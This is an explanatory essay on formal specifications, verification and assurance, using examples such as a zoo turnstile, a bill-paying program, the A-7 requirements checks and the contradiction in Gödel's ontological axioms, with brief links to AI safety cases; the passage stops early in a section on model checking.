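# Formal specifications and machine-verified models as a basis for AI assurance

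## How ordinary software is specified, tested and assured

A formal specification states what a system must do, in a language exact enough for a computer to help check the system against it. In formal verification, someone proves mathematically that every possible run of a program agrees with the specification, and a computer checks the steps of the proof. Mathematicians use similar tools to check that a theorem follows from a set of axioms. Researchers also apply them to models, which are simplified formal descriptions of things such as a program, a railway junction or a mind. All these checks relate one text to another, such as a program to its specification or a theorem to its axioms. People have to judge in other ways whether the specification or the axioms were right to begin with.

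Assurance is the work of giving people good grounds to rely on a system. Most software gets its assurance from review, tests and long use, without any proof. Researchers who want stronger assurance for AI systems borrow much of their vocabulary from ordinary software engineering, especially requirements engineering, which involves finding out what people need from a system and writing it down.

### Requirement, specification, program, domain assumption

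The basic distinctions date from the 1990s. Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, explained them using the example of a turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. A visitor puts a coin in the slot and pushes the barrier to a midway position, and then it rotates by itself and carries the visitor in. The task is to write the software for a small computer that can lock and unlock the barrier.

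The zoo has two **requirements**: nobody should enter without paying, and anybody who has paid should be able to enter. A requirement is what people want to be true in the world once the system is running. These two concern visitors, coins and entries, and would make sense even if no computer existed. Zave later wrote on her website that for requirements the environment is "the only thing". How much of the environment to include is a choice. Jackson and Zave note that the zoo's real concern may be profit, in which case the developers might recommend selling the land. They limit the scope by listing the events they will talk about: a push, an entry, a coin, a lock signal and an unlock signal.

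A **specification** states what the system must do, precisely enough that the system can be checked against it. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, adds that a programmer should be able to build the machine from the specification without knowing anything more about the environment. Jackson and Zave turn this into three rules. A specification mentions only events that the machine and the environment share, constrains only events that the machine controls, and makes the machine's actions depend only on what has already happened.

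The zoo's requirements break these rules. The turnstile sends the computer a signal for each coin and each push but none for an entry, so "entries never exceed payments" refers to something the software cannot detect. The software also cannot make anyone insert a coin.

The **program** is the code meant to do what the specification demands. Nobody can call it right or wrong without a specification to compare it with. *Formal Verification, Casually Explained* (2018) gives the example of a program that computes 1 × 1 = 2, and points out that it contains no error if its owner wants it to behave that way.

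Engineers take certain facts about the world for granted, called **domain assumptions**, when they argue that meeting the specification will satisfy the requirement. Jackson and Zave distinguish these assumptions from requirements and specifications by grammatical mood. Requirements and specifications are optative, meaning that they express wishes, while domain assumptions are indicative. An indicative statement describes the environment as it would be without the machine, or in spite of it, according to definitions that the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* takes from a later paper by the same pair. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) makes the same distinction with the words "prescriptive" and "descriptive".

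One indicative statement about the turnstile is that pushes and entries alternate, starting with a push. Observing two pushes with no entry between them would refute it. A specification expresses a wish, which observation cannot refute. When a machine does something that the specification forbids, engineers conclude that the machine is faulty and leave the specification unchanged.

### From the requirement to the specification

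The derivation starts from the zoo's first requirement, that the number of entries never exceeds the number of coins. The machine cannot produce coins, so it has to prevent entries. Because it cannot detect entries, it has to do this through pushes.

The alternation of pushes and entries now does its work. If every entry needs its own push beforehand, then at any moment

entries ≤ pushes.

So it is enough for the machine to maintain

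pushes ≤ coins,

which mentions only events that the machine can count. This is stricter than what the zoo asked for, but Jackson and Zave see no way round it, because nothing can stop an entry once the push has happened.

Preventing pushes depends on another fact, that nobody can push a locked barrier. This is known to hold if unlock and lock signals alternate, starting with an unlock. How the mechanism responds to signals that arrive out of order is unknown (it might ignore them, or break), so the specification requires the software to keep the signals alternating. While the barrier is locked and the number of pushes equals the number of coins, the software must not unlock it. When a push uses up the last coin in credit, the software must lock the barrier before the next push.

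The software has 760 milliseconds after a push to lock the barrier, because hydraulic damping guarantees at least 750 milliseconds between a push and the entry that follows, and at least 10 more before another push. To meet the second requirement, the software must unlock the barrier within 250 milliseconds after a visitor pays, and it must not lock the barrier while a coin remains in credit.

Even in this small example, the specification depends on assumptions about hydraulic damping, how barriers behave and the electrical behaviour of a lock. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) rework the example as a city park in their teaching slides, *A reference model for requirements engineering*, and find more assumptions. The fence must be too tall to climb and too deep to dig under, the power must stay on, and the coin box must never fill up. Such a list has no obvious end.

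### The relation K, S ⊢ R

Zave and Jackson gave the general form in their 1997 paper "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering". Write *R* for the requirements, *S* for the specification and *K* for the domain assumptions (K for knowledge). Then the aim is

K, S ⊢ R.

The turnstile sign, ⊢, means that what is on its right can be proved from what is on its left. If the world is as K describes it and the machine satisfies S, then R will hold.

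Jureta (2015), in *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering*, quotes the five conditions under which the 1997 paper counts the work on requirements as finished:

1. The customer has accepted each requirement, and the requirements as a whole express everything the customer wants from the project.
2. Someone has checked that each domain assumption is true of the environment.
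3. The specification obeys the three rules: it uses only shared events, leaves the environment unconstrained and does not refer to the future.
4. There is a proof of R from K and S.
5. There is a proof that K and S are consistent, that is, that no contradiction follows from them.

Jureta then removes the parts one at a time to see what each contributes. Without R, any specification that does not contradict the facts would do, regardless of what anyone wanted. Without K, engineers could write the specification without knowing about the place where the machine will run. The consistency condition is needed because everything follows from a contradiction in classical logic, so a specification that contradicts itself would provably satisfy every requirement.

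The relation K, S ⊢ R either holds or fails, so, as Jureta observes, all specifications that pass count as equally good. In the turnstile example, however, software that waits briefly before locking the barrier, in case another coin arrives, makes the turnstile run more smoothly than software that locks at once. Both satisfy the zoo's requirements, so proving K, S ⊢ R for each would not show which is better.

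Of the five conditions, only the last two call for a proof. The 1997 text describes the checks on R and K as informal, and they have to be, since they compare a text with a customer's wishes and with the world. Godfrey and colleagues give an example of what happens when the check on K fails, which they credit to Jackson. An aircraft overshot the runway on landing because its electronics would not let the pilot engage reverse thrust. Their reconstruction has four statements:

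- Requirement: the pilot can engage reverse thrust if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.
- Domain assumption: the aircraft is moving on the runway if and only if its wheels are turning.
- Domain assumption: the wheel sensors send pulses if and only if the wheels are turning.
- Specification: the software permits reverse thrust if and only if it receives pulses.

Together, the last three logically imply the requirement. But the runway was wet, and the wheels slid over the water without turning. The sensors therefore sent no pulses, and the software blocked reverse thrust, as its specification required, even though the aircraft was moving. Neither testing the software against its specification nor proving that it met the specification would have exposed this problem. Godfrey and colleagues make the general point in their slides that proving things about a model is mathematics,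 while showing that the model is correct is an empirical task.

When the requirement R cannot be proved from the domain assumptions K and the specification S (written K, S ⊢ R), engineers can strengthen the specification, strengthen the assumptions or weaken the requirement. Adding an assumption is easy and can rescue almost any proof, but it helps in practice only if the assumption is true. For example, traffic lights that never show green in both directions do not by themselves guarantee that cars never collide at the crossroads. The proof must also assume that drivers obey the lights and that their cars work. An engineer who distrusts drivers could instead strengthen the specification by having steel walls rise out of the road on red, though this would be expensive. Godfrey and colleagues advise weighing how likely each assumption is to fail and how serious the consequences would be.

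Assumptions can also stop being true. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) applies the same relation to machine-learning systems and traces many of their failures to domain assumptions that were unstated or no longer hold. The Waterloo slides add the concern that S itself is informal for such systems, because their behavior depends on their training data.

### Verification and validation

Engineers call the two kinds of checking in the five conditions verification and validation, though they do not use the words uniformly. Slides from UC Irvine reproduce the definitions that Barry Boehm, a software engineer, published in 1984. Verification determines whether the products of one phase of development fulfil the requirements set in the previous phase. Validation evaluates whether the finished software complies with the software requirements. The slides summarize verification as "Am I building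 the product right?" and validation as "Am I building the right product?"

The second question is broader than the definition beside it, because a program can meet every written requirement and still be the wrong product if the requirements were wrong. In its guidance for systems engineers, NASA keeps the question and wants engineers to ask it continually during design, while they can still afford to change direction. In its software handbook, NASA extends validation to the requirements themselves, describing it as making sure that a document defines the right behaviours. This sense is the useful one where proofs are involved. Verification checks that a system or theorem agrees with a stated specification or set of axioms, and validation checks that the specification, axioms or model are the right ones.

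A railway crossing example from the Waterloo slides shows how a system can pass verification against a requirement that omits possible hazards. The requirement is that the gate is down whenever a train is in the crossing. The specification is to lower the gate when an approaching train is 200 metres away. If the gate takes 10 seconds to come down and trains travel at less than 20 metres a second, the specification meets the requirement and verification succeeds. Godfrey and colleagues then ask whether a car already on the tracks has time to get off, and whether the falling gate might trap it. The proof doesn't address these questions because the requirement covers only the train and the gate, so a person has to identify the hazards to the car.

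### Everyday practice

Few projects write anything as exact as the turnstile specification. SWEBOK's *Software Requirements*, a chapter in a guide to software engineering's body of knowledge, divides requirements work into elicitation (finding out what people need), analysis, specification and validation, and reports wide agreement that projects are critically vulnerable when they do this work poorly. Jureta describes written requirements ranging from bare to-do lists to formal specifications for a model checker, a program that searches every reachable state of a model for a violation of a stated property. Most requirements are written in natural language. Teams start from information that is incomplete, imprecise and partly contradictory, and improve it step by step.

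Developers validate software mostly by letting people see or try versions of it. Course notes from BYU list prototypes, frequent builds that users can try, usability tests, and alpha and beta tests, in which selected users run the software before its general release. Developers verify software by reading one another's code and running automated tests, each of which feeds the program a chosen input and compares the output with an expected one. Some of the remaining faults then show up in real use.

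Tests take little effort and catch many mistakes, but each one covers a single case. To match a proof, tests would have to exercise every combination of code path and variable values. *Formal Verification, Casually Explained* lists this among the assumptions of conventional testing and treats it as unrealistic. The tests would also have to be free of mistakes themselves, and someone would have to update them whenever the specification changed.

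Most teams accept this mainly because verification is expensive. The essay's best example of large-scale verification is Ironclad, a Microsoft Research project that built a complete set of verified software from scratch. The team wrote about five lines of verification code for every line of ordinary code, and by informal estimates the project cost roughly ten times as much as comparable conventional software. According to the essay, verification was not yet economical enough for wide use in industry in early 2018, but was expected to become so within a decade. The essay's figures are based on the tools of that period.

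Standards fall between informal sentences and full proof. The international standard for requirements engineering is ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, *Systems and software engineering* (2018). It defines a requirement as a statement that expresses a need and its constraints and conditions, and a note adds that the statement should be specific, precise and unambiguous. Its outline for a software requirements document has a place for assumptions and dependencies, which is where K would go. The standard also uses "verification" in its own sense. *Requirements verification* confirms that the requirements are well-formed, and *requirements validation* confirms that they define the system stakeholders intended.

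The standard treats a set of requirements separately from its members, since requirements that are each in good order can still fail together. Modern Requirements, a software vendor, summarises the five qualities that the set should have:

- complete: the set covers everything that the solution needs;
- consistent: no requirement contradicts another, and terms keep their meaning throughout;
- feasible: a team can build all of it within the real budget, schedule and technical limits;
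- comprehensible;
- able to be validated against what the stakeholders actually want.

This list is meant for reviewing documents written in plain English. Careful readers therefore judge whether a document is "complete" and "consistent", whereas logicians use both words for properties that can be proved.

### Assurance cases

When a failure could injure people or cost a lot of money, regulators and customers often want an assurance case rather than test results alone. An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It starts with a claim about the system and the conditions under which the claim should hold. Its writers divide that claim into narrower ones, explain why the narrower claims together are enough, and continue until each is small enough for a piece of evidence to support. They also state their assumptions, so that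 an independent assessor can challenge those as well as the reasoning.

A case for the railway crossing might claim that no train ever meets a road vehicle there. One branch would claim that the controller lowers the gate at 200 metres, which a proof or a set of tests could support. Another would cover the gate, using timed trials in summer and in frost. A third would use speed records to show that trains stay below 20 metres a second. A fourth would cover the trapped car, perhaps with a sensor on the tracks. The proof would support only the claim about the controller. AI developers have begun to write arguments of this kind, usually called safety cases, about their own systems.

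### A program that pays bills

A smaller example will serve for the finer points. Suppose that a program pays bills from a bank account. The owner's requirement is that at most 1,000 dollars a day leaves the account without a person's approval. A developer drafts three rules for the program:

1. Pay if the amount is 100 dollars or less.
2. Refuse if the payee is not on the approved list.
3. Pay if the amount exceeds 100 dollars and a person has approved.

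The sentence about 1,000 dollars is the requirement, because it concerns money in an account. The three rules are a draft specification, because they concern what the program does with a bill. One domain assumption is that no money leaves the account by another route. Another is that a person gave every approval the program has on record.

The rules are optative, meaning they describe how the program should behave. If the program breaks one, the developer repairs the program. Some authors propose to rest trust in AI on a machine-verified theory of the human mind. Such a theory is indicative, meaning it describes something that already exists, so where the theory and the mind disagree, the theory needs repair. What would such a theory provide that a specification of the AI system does not, and what would it lack?

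## What it means for a specification or theory to be consistent and complete

A careful reader can find a mistake in the three draft rules for the bill-paying program without a computer. Suppose bill 17 is for 80 dollars and comes from a payee who is not on the approved list. Rule 1 requires the program to pay the bill because the amount is at most 100 dollars, but rule 2 requires the program to refuse it. No program can do both, so changing the code cannot make the program satisfy the specification.

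In logic, a **theory** is a set of axioms in a formal language, together with everything that follows from them by fixed rules of inference. A theory is **consistent** if one cannot derive both a sentence and its negation from it, and inconsistent otherwise. Consistency depends only on the axioms and rules, so someone could establish it without knowing what the axioms are about.

### Why a contradiction proves everything

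It would be natural to expect a contradiction about bill 17 to spoil only the conclusions about bill 17. In classical logic it spoils all of them. Anyone who accepts the draft rules and the facts about the bill can argue as follows:

1. The program pays bill 17 (by rule 1).
2. The program does not pay bill 17 (by rule 2).
3. Either the program pays bill 17, or no money leaves the account today. (This follows from line 1, because "A or B" is true whenever A is.)
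4. No money leaves the account today. (This follows from lines 2 and 3, because line 2 rules out that the program pays bill 17.)

The same argument works with any other sentence in place of "no money leaves the account today", including "ten thousand dollars leave the account today". Logicians call this the principle of explosion. This is why the conditions for finished requirements work include a proof of consistency. Without one, a safety proof could pass a machine check at every step and still be worthless.

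Paraconsistent logics block one of the steps above, so a contradiction does not imply every statement. The logics of widely used proof assistants such as Isabelle and Lean allow all of those steps.

### Proving consistency with an interpretation

A single derivation of a contradiction shows that a theory is inconsistent. Showing that a theory is consistent is harder, because a long search that finds no contradiction does not rule one out. The usual method is to give an **interpretation**, which is a choice of objects and relations for the theory's symbols that makes all its axioms true. The rules of inference lead from true sentences only to true sentences, so everything derived from the axioms is also true in that interpretation. A sentence and its negation cannot both be true in one interpretation, so nobody can derive both.

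Consider a small theory with one relation, "before", and three axioms:

- Nothing is before itself.
- If x is before y and y is before z, then x is before z.
- Every object is before some other object.

The whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on satisfy all three axioms if "before" means "less than", so the theory is consistent, even if the person who wrote them was thinking of moments in time.

This proof takes the whole numbers for granted. No finite collection satisfies the axioms, because every object must be before another and the chain can never return to an earlier object. Someone who doubts infinite collections could therefore doubt the proof. Without the axiom that every object is before another, a single object that is before nothing satisfies the remaining axioms, and even a sceptic can check this by inspection. In general, an interpretation establishes consistency relative to the background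 logic and the mathematics needed to describe the interpretation.

A proof that one theory is consistent can depend on the consistency of another. In *Mathematical Foundations of Consciousness*, an early attempt at axioms for consciousness, Miranker and Zuckerman (2008) add axioms to set theory for "consciousness operators", which are operations on sets meant to characterize experience. They show that an operation already definable in set theory satisfies the new axioms, and conclude that the axioms are consistent. This assumes the consistency of their underlying set theory, which is unusual in allowing sets to contain themselves. For that they rely on a result by Peter Aczel and others, which derives it from the consistency of the more familiar axioms without the axiom of foundation. Mathematicians trust those axioms mainly because nobody has found a contradiction in a century of use. The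 consistency proof provides no evidence that the new axioms describe consciousness, because the operation it uses exists in set theory whether or not it has anything to do with experience.

### The bill-paying rules in eight cases

The draft rules mention three facts about a bill: whether the amount is at most 100 dollars, whether the payee is on the approved list, and whether a person has approved the payment. Each has two possible values, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cases. The last column of the table shows the result of a repair described below.

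| At most 100 dollars? | Payee listed? | Approved? | Draft rules | Repaired rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | pay | pay |
| yes | yes | no | pay | pay |
| yes | no | yes | pay and refuse | refuse |
| yes | no | no | pay and refuse | refuse |
| no | yes | yes | pay | pay |
| no | yes | no | no instruction | refuse |
| no | no | yes | pay and refuse | refuse |
| no | no | no | refuse | refuse |

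The draft rules require conflicting actions in three cases, all with unlisted payees. They require nothing for a large, unapproved bill from a listed payee, so a program could pay every such bill, refuse them all or crash and still satisfy the draft specification, even though the owner is worried about precisely these large payments without approval.

The draft rules do not contradict each other on their own, but they can all be true only if unlisted payees never send a bill that is small or approved. The program does not control which bills arrive, and under Jackson and Zave's rules a specification may not constrain events that only the environment controls. Engineers therefore check the draft rules together with the statement that any kind of bill may arrive, and this combination is contradictory. A specification is consistent if it never requires incompatible actions in any situation the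 system may face.

One way to repair the rules is this:

1. Refuse if the payee is not on the approved list.
2. Pay if the payee is listed and either the amount is at most 100 dollars or a person has approved.
3. Refuse in every other case.

No two of these rules apply to the same bill, so the specification is consistent. It is also **case-complete**, meaning it has a rule for every situation that its own terms can describe.

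The repair required decisions that a consistency check cannot settle. For example, when a person has approved a large payment to an unlisted payee, the owner may have wanted the approval to override the list, but the check shows only that the draft required both "pay" and "refuse". Writing either "pay" or "refuse" in each of the eight rows always produces a consistent and case-complete specification. There are 2⁸ = 256 such specifications, including one that requires paying every bill and one that requires refusing every bill.

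A rule that begins "in every other case" also makes case-completeness very easy to achieve, since it covers cases that nobody has thought about. Refusing by default does little harm with bills, but it can be dangerous on an aircraft. The specification for the aircraft that slid along a wet runway had no missing case, yet the software refused reverse thrust whenever it received no pulses from the wheels.

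The terms of the specification also limit case-completeness. The repaired rules have no term for a bill in euros, a second copy of a bill already paid, or a scan with an illegible amount. A program given such a bill must either handle it under one of the eight rows or fail in a way the specification does not describe.

The repaired rules also do not guarantee the owner's requirement that at most 1,000 dollars a day leaves the account without a person's approval. If listed payees send eleven bills of 100 dollars on the same day, the program pays all 1,100 dollars without approval. In the notation of the last section, K, S ⊢ R does not hold, so the specification is not **sufficient** for the requirement.

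To fix this, the developer needs to add a term for the total of the unapproved payments already made that day. The program may then pay a small unapproved bill only if the payment would not take the total above 1,000 dollars. This condition adds a yes-or-no question, which doubles the number of cases to sixteen. The requirement now follows from the specification and the two domain assumptions, that no money leaves by another route and that a person gave every recorded approval. But it also follows from a specification that refuses every bill, because nobody wrote down that the owner also wants the program to pay bills.

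### Checks of real requirements documents

A person can fill in a table with eight rows by hand, but requirements for aircraft contain hundreds of rows, with conditions that overlap in ways that are hard to see. *Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications* (Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw, 1996) reports the results of running such checks by computer on the requirements for the flight software of the A-7, a US Navy attack aircraft. The software had more than 16,000 lines of assembly code, and its requirements were already written as tables.

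Two of the properties their tool checked correspond to the two kinds of fault in the bill-paying rules. *Coverage* means that the entries in a row of a table leave no case out, and *disjointness* means that no two conflicting entries apply at once. The researchers call the whole procedure "consistency checking", and it also finds type errors and circular definitions. A specification can therefore fail their consistency check without containing a contradiction.

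In one experiment, the tool examined 36 tables that define outputs by conditions, with 98 rows in all, and reported 19 errors. Two were false alarms, because the tool lacked information about how two input devices could be set. The other 17, in 11 tables, were real, and all were missing cases. Nine came from overlooking the third possible value of one variable. Three more arose because the revised document divided steering into four phases instead of the earlier three, and some tables had not been updated to match.

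Heitmeyer and colleagues suggest why all the surviving errors were omissions. When two entries overlap, a reviewer can compare them on the page. To notice a missing case, the reviewer has to know every value a variable can take, and the document gave that information elsewhere or not at all.

In the other experiment, they checked three much larger tables describing how the software switches between modes of operation. These have 700 rows, and the tool compared 4,319 pairs of conditions. It found 57 overlaps, 54 of them in the table for weapons. In one of the other three overlaps, the same event could take the navigation system from its inertial mode into either of two modes. A few of the 57 were probably harmless, since some of the events may be impossible in practice. Many of the overlaps in the weapons table came from ambiguities in the older prose documents.

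The two experiments took a total of 245 seconds of computing time. Before publication, two teams had carefully reviewed the same document: computer scientists at the Naval Research Laboratory, including one of the three researchers, and the engineers who maintained the software.

Mats Heimdahl and Nancy Leveson did a similar study of TCAS II, a system that warns airline pilots of an impending collision, and published it in full in 1996. Their tool checked that the specification gave a response to every possible input event and that no event could lead to two different states. Heitmeyer and colleagues, who compare the two methods, report that the tool covered large portions of the TCAS II requirements and found errors that an extensive manual review had missed.

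The two studies make a good case for letting a computer do this part of the work, but they do not show whether the table entries were correct, because neither tool had anything to compare them with. Heitmeyer and colleagues propose checking consistency first, then having people run the specification in a simulator to see whether it captures what the customer wanted.

*Completeness in Formal Specification Language Design for Process-Control Systems* describes 26 formal criteria that Leveson and her colleagues drew up in the mid-1980s to find missing, incorrect and ambiguous requirements in systems that control physical processes. The list later grew to more than 60. It has served as a checklist, and trials on American and Japanese spacecraft supported its usefulness for finding information that engineers commonly leave out. The growth of the list is a reason for caution, because a specification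 that met all 26 original criteria could still have failed one added later.

### Five meanings of "complete"

"Completeness" can refer to at least five properties, including case-completeness and sufficiency, and proving one does not prove another.

| Sense | Meaning | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Case-complete | The specification says what to do in every situation that its own terms can describe | A check of the cases |
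| Sufficient for the requirement | The requirement follows from the specification and the domain assumptions | A proof, plus evidence that the assumptions are true |
| Negation-complete | The theory proves or refutes every sentence of its language | A proof about the theory |
| Complete proof system | Whatever is true in every interpretation of some axioms can be derived from them | A proof about the logic |
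| Adequate | The description leaves out nothing that matters about the thing described | A judgement about the world |

Kurt Gödel proved the most famous results about two of these, one positive and one negative. In 1930 he published a proof that first-order logic has a complete proof system. In first-order logic, variables stand for objects, and one cannot say "for every property". Gödel showed that if a sentence is true in every interpretation of a first-order theory, it can be derived from the axioms. It follows that every consistent first-order theory has an interpretation, so the method described above for proving consistency is always available in principle, although the interpretation may be hard to find.

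Many proof assistants use higher-order logic, in which variables can also stand for properties. Whether a proof system for this logic can be complete depends on which interpretations are allowed. *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument* (Benzmüller and Scott, 2025) explains that complete proof systems exist if an interpretation may leave out some of the properties that "every property" would ordinarily cover. If an interpretation must include them all, no program can list all the valid sentences, so no proof system is complete. Anything proved under the looser reading also holds under the strict one.

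A complete proof system does not make a theory negation-complete. For example, the axioms of the theory of "before" do not settle whether some object has nothing before it. The answer is yes for the whole numbers from 0 upwards, and no if the negative numbers are included. Both interpretations satisfy the axioms. Since everything that follows from the axioms is true in both, neither "some object has nothing before it" nor its negation follows.

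There is nothing wrong with such a theory, since its author may want axioms that fit many different orderings. To settle whether there is a first object, the author can add an axiom that there is one. One might then hope to keep adding axioms until the theory proves or refutes every sentence in its language.

### The incompleteness theorems of 1931

Gödel showed in 1931 that for many theories this hope is vain. His first incompleteness theorem, in its modern form, applies to every theory that meets three conditions:

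- A computer program could list all its axioms.
- It is consistent.
- It can express addition and multiplication of whole numbers, and its axioms are strong enough to prove certain basic facts about them.

The language of every such theory contains a sentence that the theory neither proves nor refutes. Adding that sentence as a new axiom does not make the theory complete, because the enlarged theory meets the same three conditions and so leaves some other sentence undecided.

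Gödel's proof assigns a number to every sentence and every derivation, so that claims about derivations become claims about numbers. He then constructs an arithmetical sentence G that is true exactly when no number encodes a derivation of G in the theory. If G had a derivation, one could calculate with its number to prove within the theory that G has a derivation. This is equivalent to the negation of G, so the theory would be inconsistent.

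Now suppose that the theory refuted G. It would then prove that some number encodes a derivation of G. But no derivation of G exists, and the theory can prove of each individual number (0, 1, 2 and so on) that it does not encode one. Gödel ruled out this case by assuming slightly more than consistency, namely that the theory never proves that some number has a property while also proving of each individual number that it lacks that property. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a different sentence for which consistency alone is enough.

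The second incompleteness theorem concerns consistency. It requires the theory to contain somewhat more arithmetic, enough to formalize reasoning about its own derivations. The theory can then express the claim "no contradiction can be derived from these axioms" as a sentence of arithmetic, but if it is consistent, it cannot prove that sentence. The first half of the argument above shows that if the theory is consistent, G has no derivation. Since G amounts to the claim that G has no derivation, the theory can prove that its consistency implies G. If it could also prove its consistency, it could prove G, which is impossible for a consistent theory.

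A theory would not be more trustworthy for proving its own consistency, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. If a theory is strong enough for the theorem to apply, any proof of its consistency has to use something the theory does not contain. Mathematicians therefore settle for relative consistency results of the kind Miranker and Zuckerman use.

### Theories that settle every sentence

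The conditions of the theorems matter because some useful theories don't meet them. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger proved that the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition but no general multiplication, now called Presburger arithmetic, is consistent and negation-complete. A program can determine whether any given sentence in its language is true, although the time needed can grow enormously with the sentence's length.

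The language can express that every number is either even or odd, since an even number is the sum of some number and itself, and it can express multiplication by a fixed number, because 3x is x + x + x. It also covers the arithmetic in the amended bill-paying rules. Let t be the day's unapproved total and a the amount of a new unapproved bill. The program pays only if t + a ≤ 1,000, and Presburger's method can decide the claim that the new total then stays within the limit. Heitmeyer and colleagues faced the same issue with their tables, because no program can evaluate every condition that an engineer might write. They set out to identify restricted kinds of condition that a program can always decide.

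Gödel's theorem does not apply to Presburger arithmetic, which is too weak to encode derivations as numbers. Presburger arithmetic can prove or refute every statement it can express, but it cannot express most of what interests mathematicians about the whole numbers. For instance, it cannot define a prime number, since that would require multiplying two unknown numbers. Peano arithmetic adds multiplication and covers far more of the subject, but it is not negation-complete. A theory can therefore lose negation-completeness as it becomes more adequate to its subject.

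A theory that includes multiplication can still be negation-complete. Alfred Tarski proved this for the elementary theory of the real numbers, which has both addition and multiplication. That theory cannot define the whole numbers among the reals, so Gödel's construction cannot be carried out in it.

These results help to assess any claim to have a "complete and consistent" theory of a subject such as banking or the mind. The claim is false if "complete" means negation-complete, the theory contains ordinary arithmetic, and a program can list its axioms. If the theory is weaker, the claim may be true, and someone may be able to prove it. If "complete" means case-complete, as in a specification, Gödel's theorems do not rule out the claim, and the repaired bill-paying rules are an example of a specification that is both consistent and complete. If "complete" means that the theory leaves out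 nothing important about its subject, the theorems do not refute the claim, but the evidence for it would have to come from the subject, because a proof inside the theory cannot show that nothing important is missing.

### The contradiction in Gödel's own axioms

Gödel left a set of axioms for his ontological argument that turned out to be inconsistent. The argument is meant to prove that a God-like being exists necessarily. Benzmüller and Scott recount that Gödel showed the logician Dana Scott a brief sketch of it in the spring of 1970. Scott discussed a slightly modified version in a seminar, and it spread from there. A manuscript dated 1970 later turned up among Gödel's papers.

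The argument uses modal logic, in which one can say that something is necessarily true, meaning roughly that it is true in every possible world. Gödel takes the notion of a "positive" property as basic. A being is God-like if it has every positive property. One property necessarily implies another if, in every possible world, whatever has the one also has the other. The contradiction arises from three axioms and two definitions:

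- Axiom: of any property and its negation, exactly one is positive.
- Axiom: whatever a positive property necessarily implies is also positive.
- Axiom: necessary existence is positive.
- Definition: a property is an *essence* of x if it necessarily implies every property that x has.
- Definition: x has *necessary existence* if, for every essence of x, there is necessarily something that has that essence.

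Gödel's definition of essence does not require a thing to have the property that counts as its essence. Benzmüller and Scott trace the contradiction to this omission. A property that nothing could have, such as being different from oneself, implies every property, because nothing could have it and lack some other property. Under Gödel's definition, it is therefore an essence of everything.

If some object had necessary existence, something would have to be different from itself. That is impossible, so nothing can have necessary existence. A property that nothing can have implies every property, so necessary existence implies being different from oneself. Since necessary existence is positive, being different from oneself must be positive too. But being different from oneself is also impossible, so it implies its own negation, being identical to oneself, which must then be positive as well.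 This contradicts the axiom that only one of the two is positive.

Although the derivation is short, nobody reported for more than forty years that the axioms were inconsistent. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo, in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* (2016), report that Leo-II, a program that searches for proofs in higher-order logic, found the contradiction automatically in 2013. Its output was hard to read, so they needed a good deal of time to understand and check it, and had to reconstruct the argument in the proof assistant Isabelle.

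People had come close to finding the inconsistency before. Benzmüller and Scott point out that the philosopher Robert Adams had noticed that a property necessarily false of everything would be an essence of everything, and that unwelcome conclusions followed, though he did not call the axioms inconsistent. In *Odifreddi*, a mailing list discussion, Chow (2022) replied to Benzmüller that a problem with Gödel's literal wording and a way to repair it were already known. He credited the program with discovering how bad the problem was.

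*Theory GoedelVariantHOML1poss*, one of the project's Isabelle files, records that a program searched for an interpretation of the axioms and found none. This suggested that the axioms were inconsistent but did not prove it, because a consistent theory might have only interpretations that are too large for the program to find. A few lines later, the file proves the inconsistency by deriving "False" from the axioms. Benzmüller (2026), in *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4*, has since proved it again in another proof assistant, Lean, so the result no longer depends on Isabelle alone.

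Scott's version avoided the problem because his definition of essence has an extra clause, which requires x to have the property. Nothing is different from itself, so the clause prevents that property from being an essence of anything. Scott found the clause natural and added it without knowing that Gödel's wording led to a contradiction. *Computer Science and Metaphysics* (2019) credits this small change with keeping the axioms consistent. One of Gödel's earlier drafts contains the same clause, and historians do not know whether he left it out of the 1970 manuscript on purpose.

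With the clause restored, the program that had found no interpretation of the axioms immediately finds one, with a single possible world containing a single, God-like object. This proves that the axioms are consistent. But consistency can be a weak result, since an interpretation this simple is far from what people have in mind when they think about God and the ways the world might have been.

Benzmüller and Scott explore another repair, which keeps Gödel's definition of essence but changes the meaning of "necessarily implies" so that an impossible property no longer implies everything. With this change, the program finds two interpretations, each with one world and one object. The object is God-like in one interpretation, but in the other it is not, and the impossible property counts as positive. The axioms at that stage therefore left open whether the impossible property was positive, just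 as the axioms for "before" leave open whether there is a first object. A further axiom, based on a footnote in Gödel's manuscript, rules out the interpretation without a God-like being.

The repaired axioms imply that whatever is true is necessarily true, a result logicians call modal collapse. Many readers will find this hard to accept, though Benzmüller and Scott think Gödel probably welcomed it. A reader who believes that some things could have turned out differently has to reject at least one of the axioms, even though they are consistent and the machine has checked every step.

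The footnote also causes difficulties because it extends an axiom about combining positive properties to "any number" of them, which, taken literally, includes none. Benzmüller (2026), in *Proofs Without Nominals*, uses this empty combination to answer three questions that the earlier study left open, but judges the answers too easily obtained to be convincing. He then restricts the axiom to combinations of at least two different properties and obtains the same answers. However, in the version where "necessarily implies" has the new meaning, the axioms with this restriction no longer suffice to prove that a God-like being is possible, unless the new meaning is used only in the definition of essence. Isabelle and Lean confirm the proofs under each wording, but the choice between the wordings depends on what Gödel meant by his footnote and on what one takes a positive property to be.

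## How a machine checks a specification, a program or a theory

Isabelle and Lean can check a proof of almost anything people can state in a formal language, but someone has to supply the proof. Engineers often start instead with a model checker, which needs only a model of the system and a property to check. It searches the model's possible behaviors for one that violates the property.

### Model checking

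A model of the bill-paying program can have a single number as its state, the day's unapproved total t. The total starts at 0, and one bill arrives at each step. In the simplest version, every bill is for 100 dollars, comes from a listed payee and lacks approval. The property to check is the owner's requirement that t ≤ 1,000.

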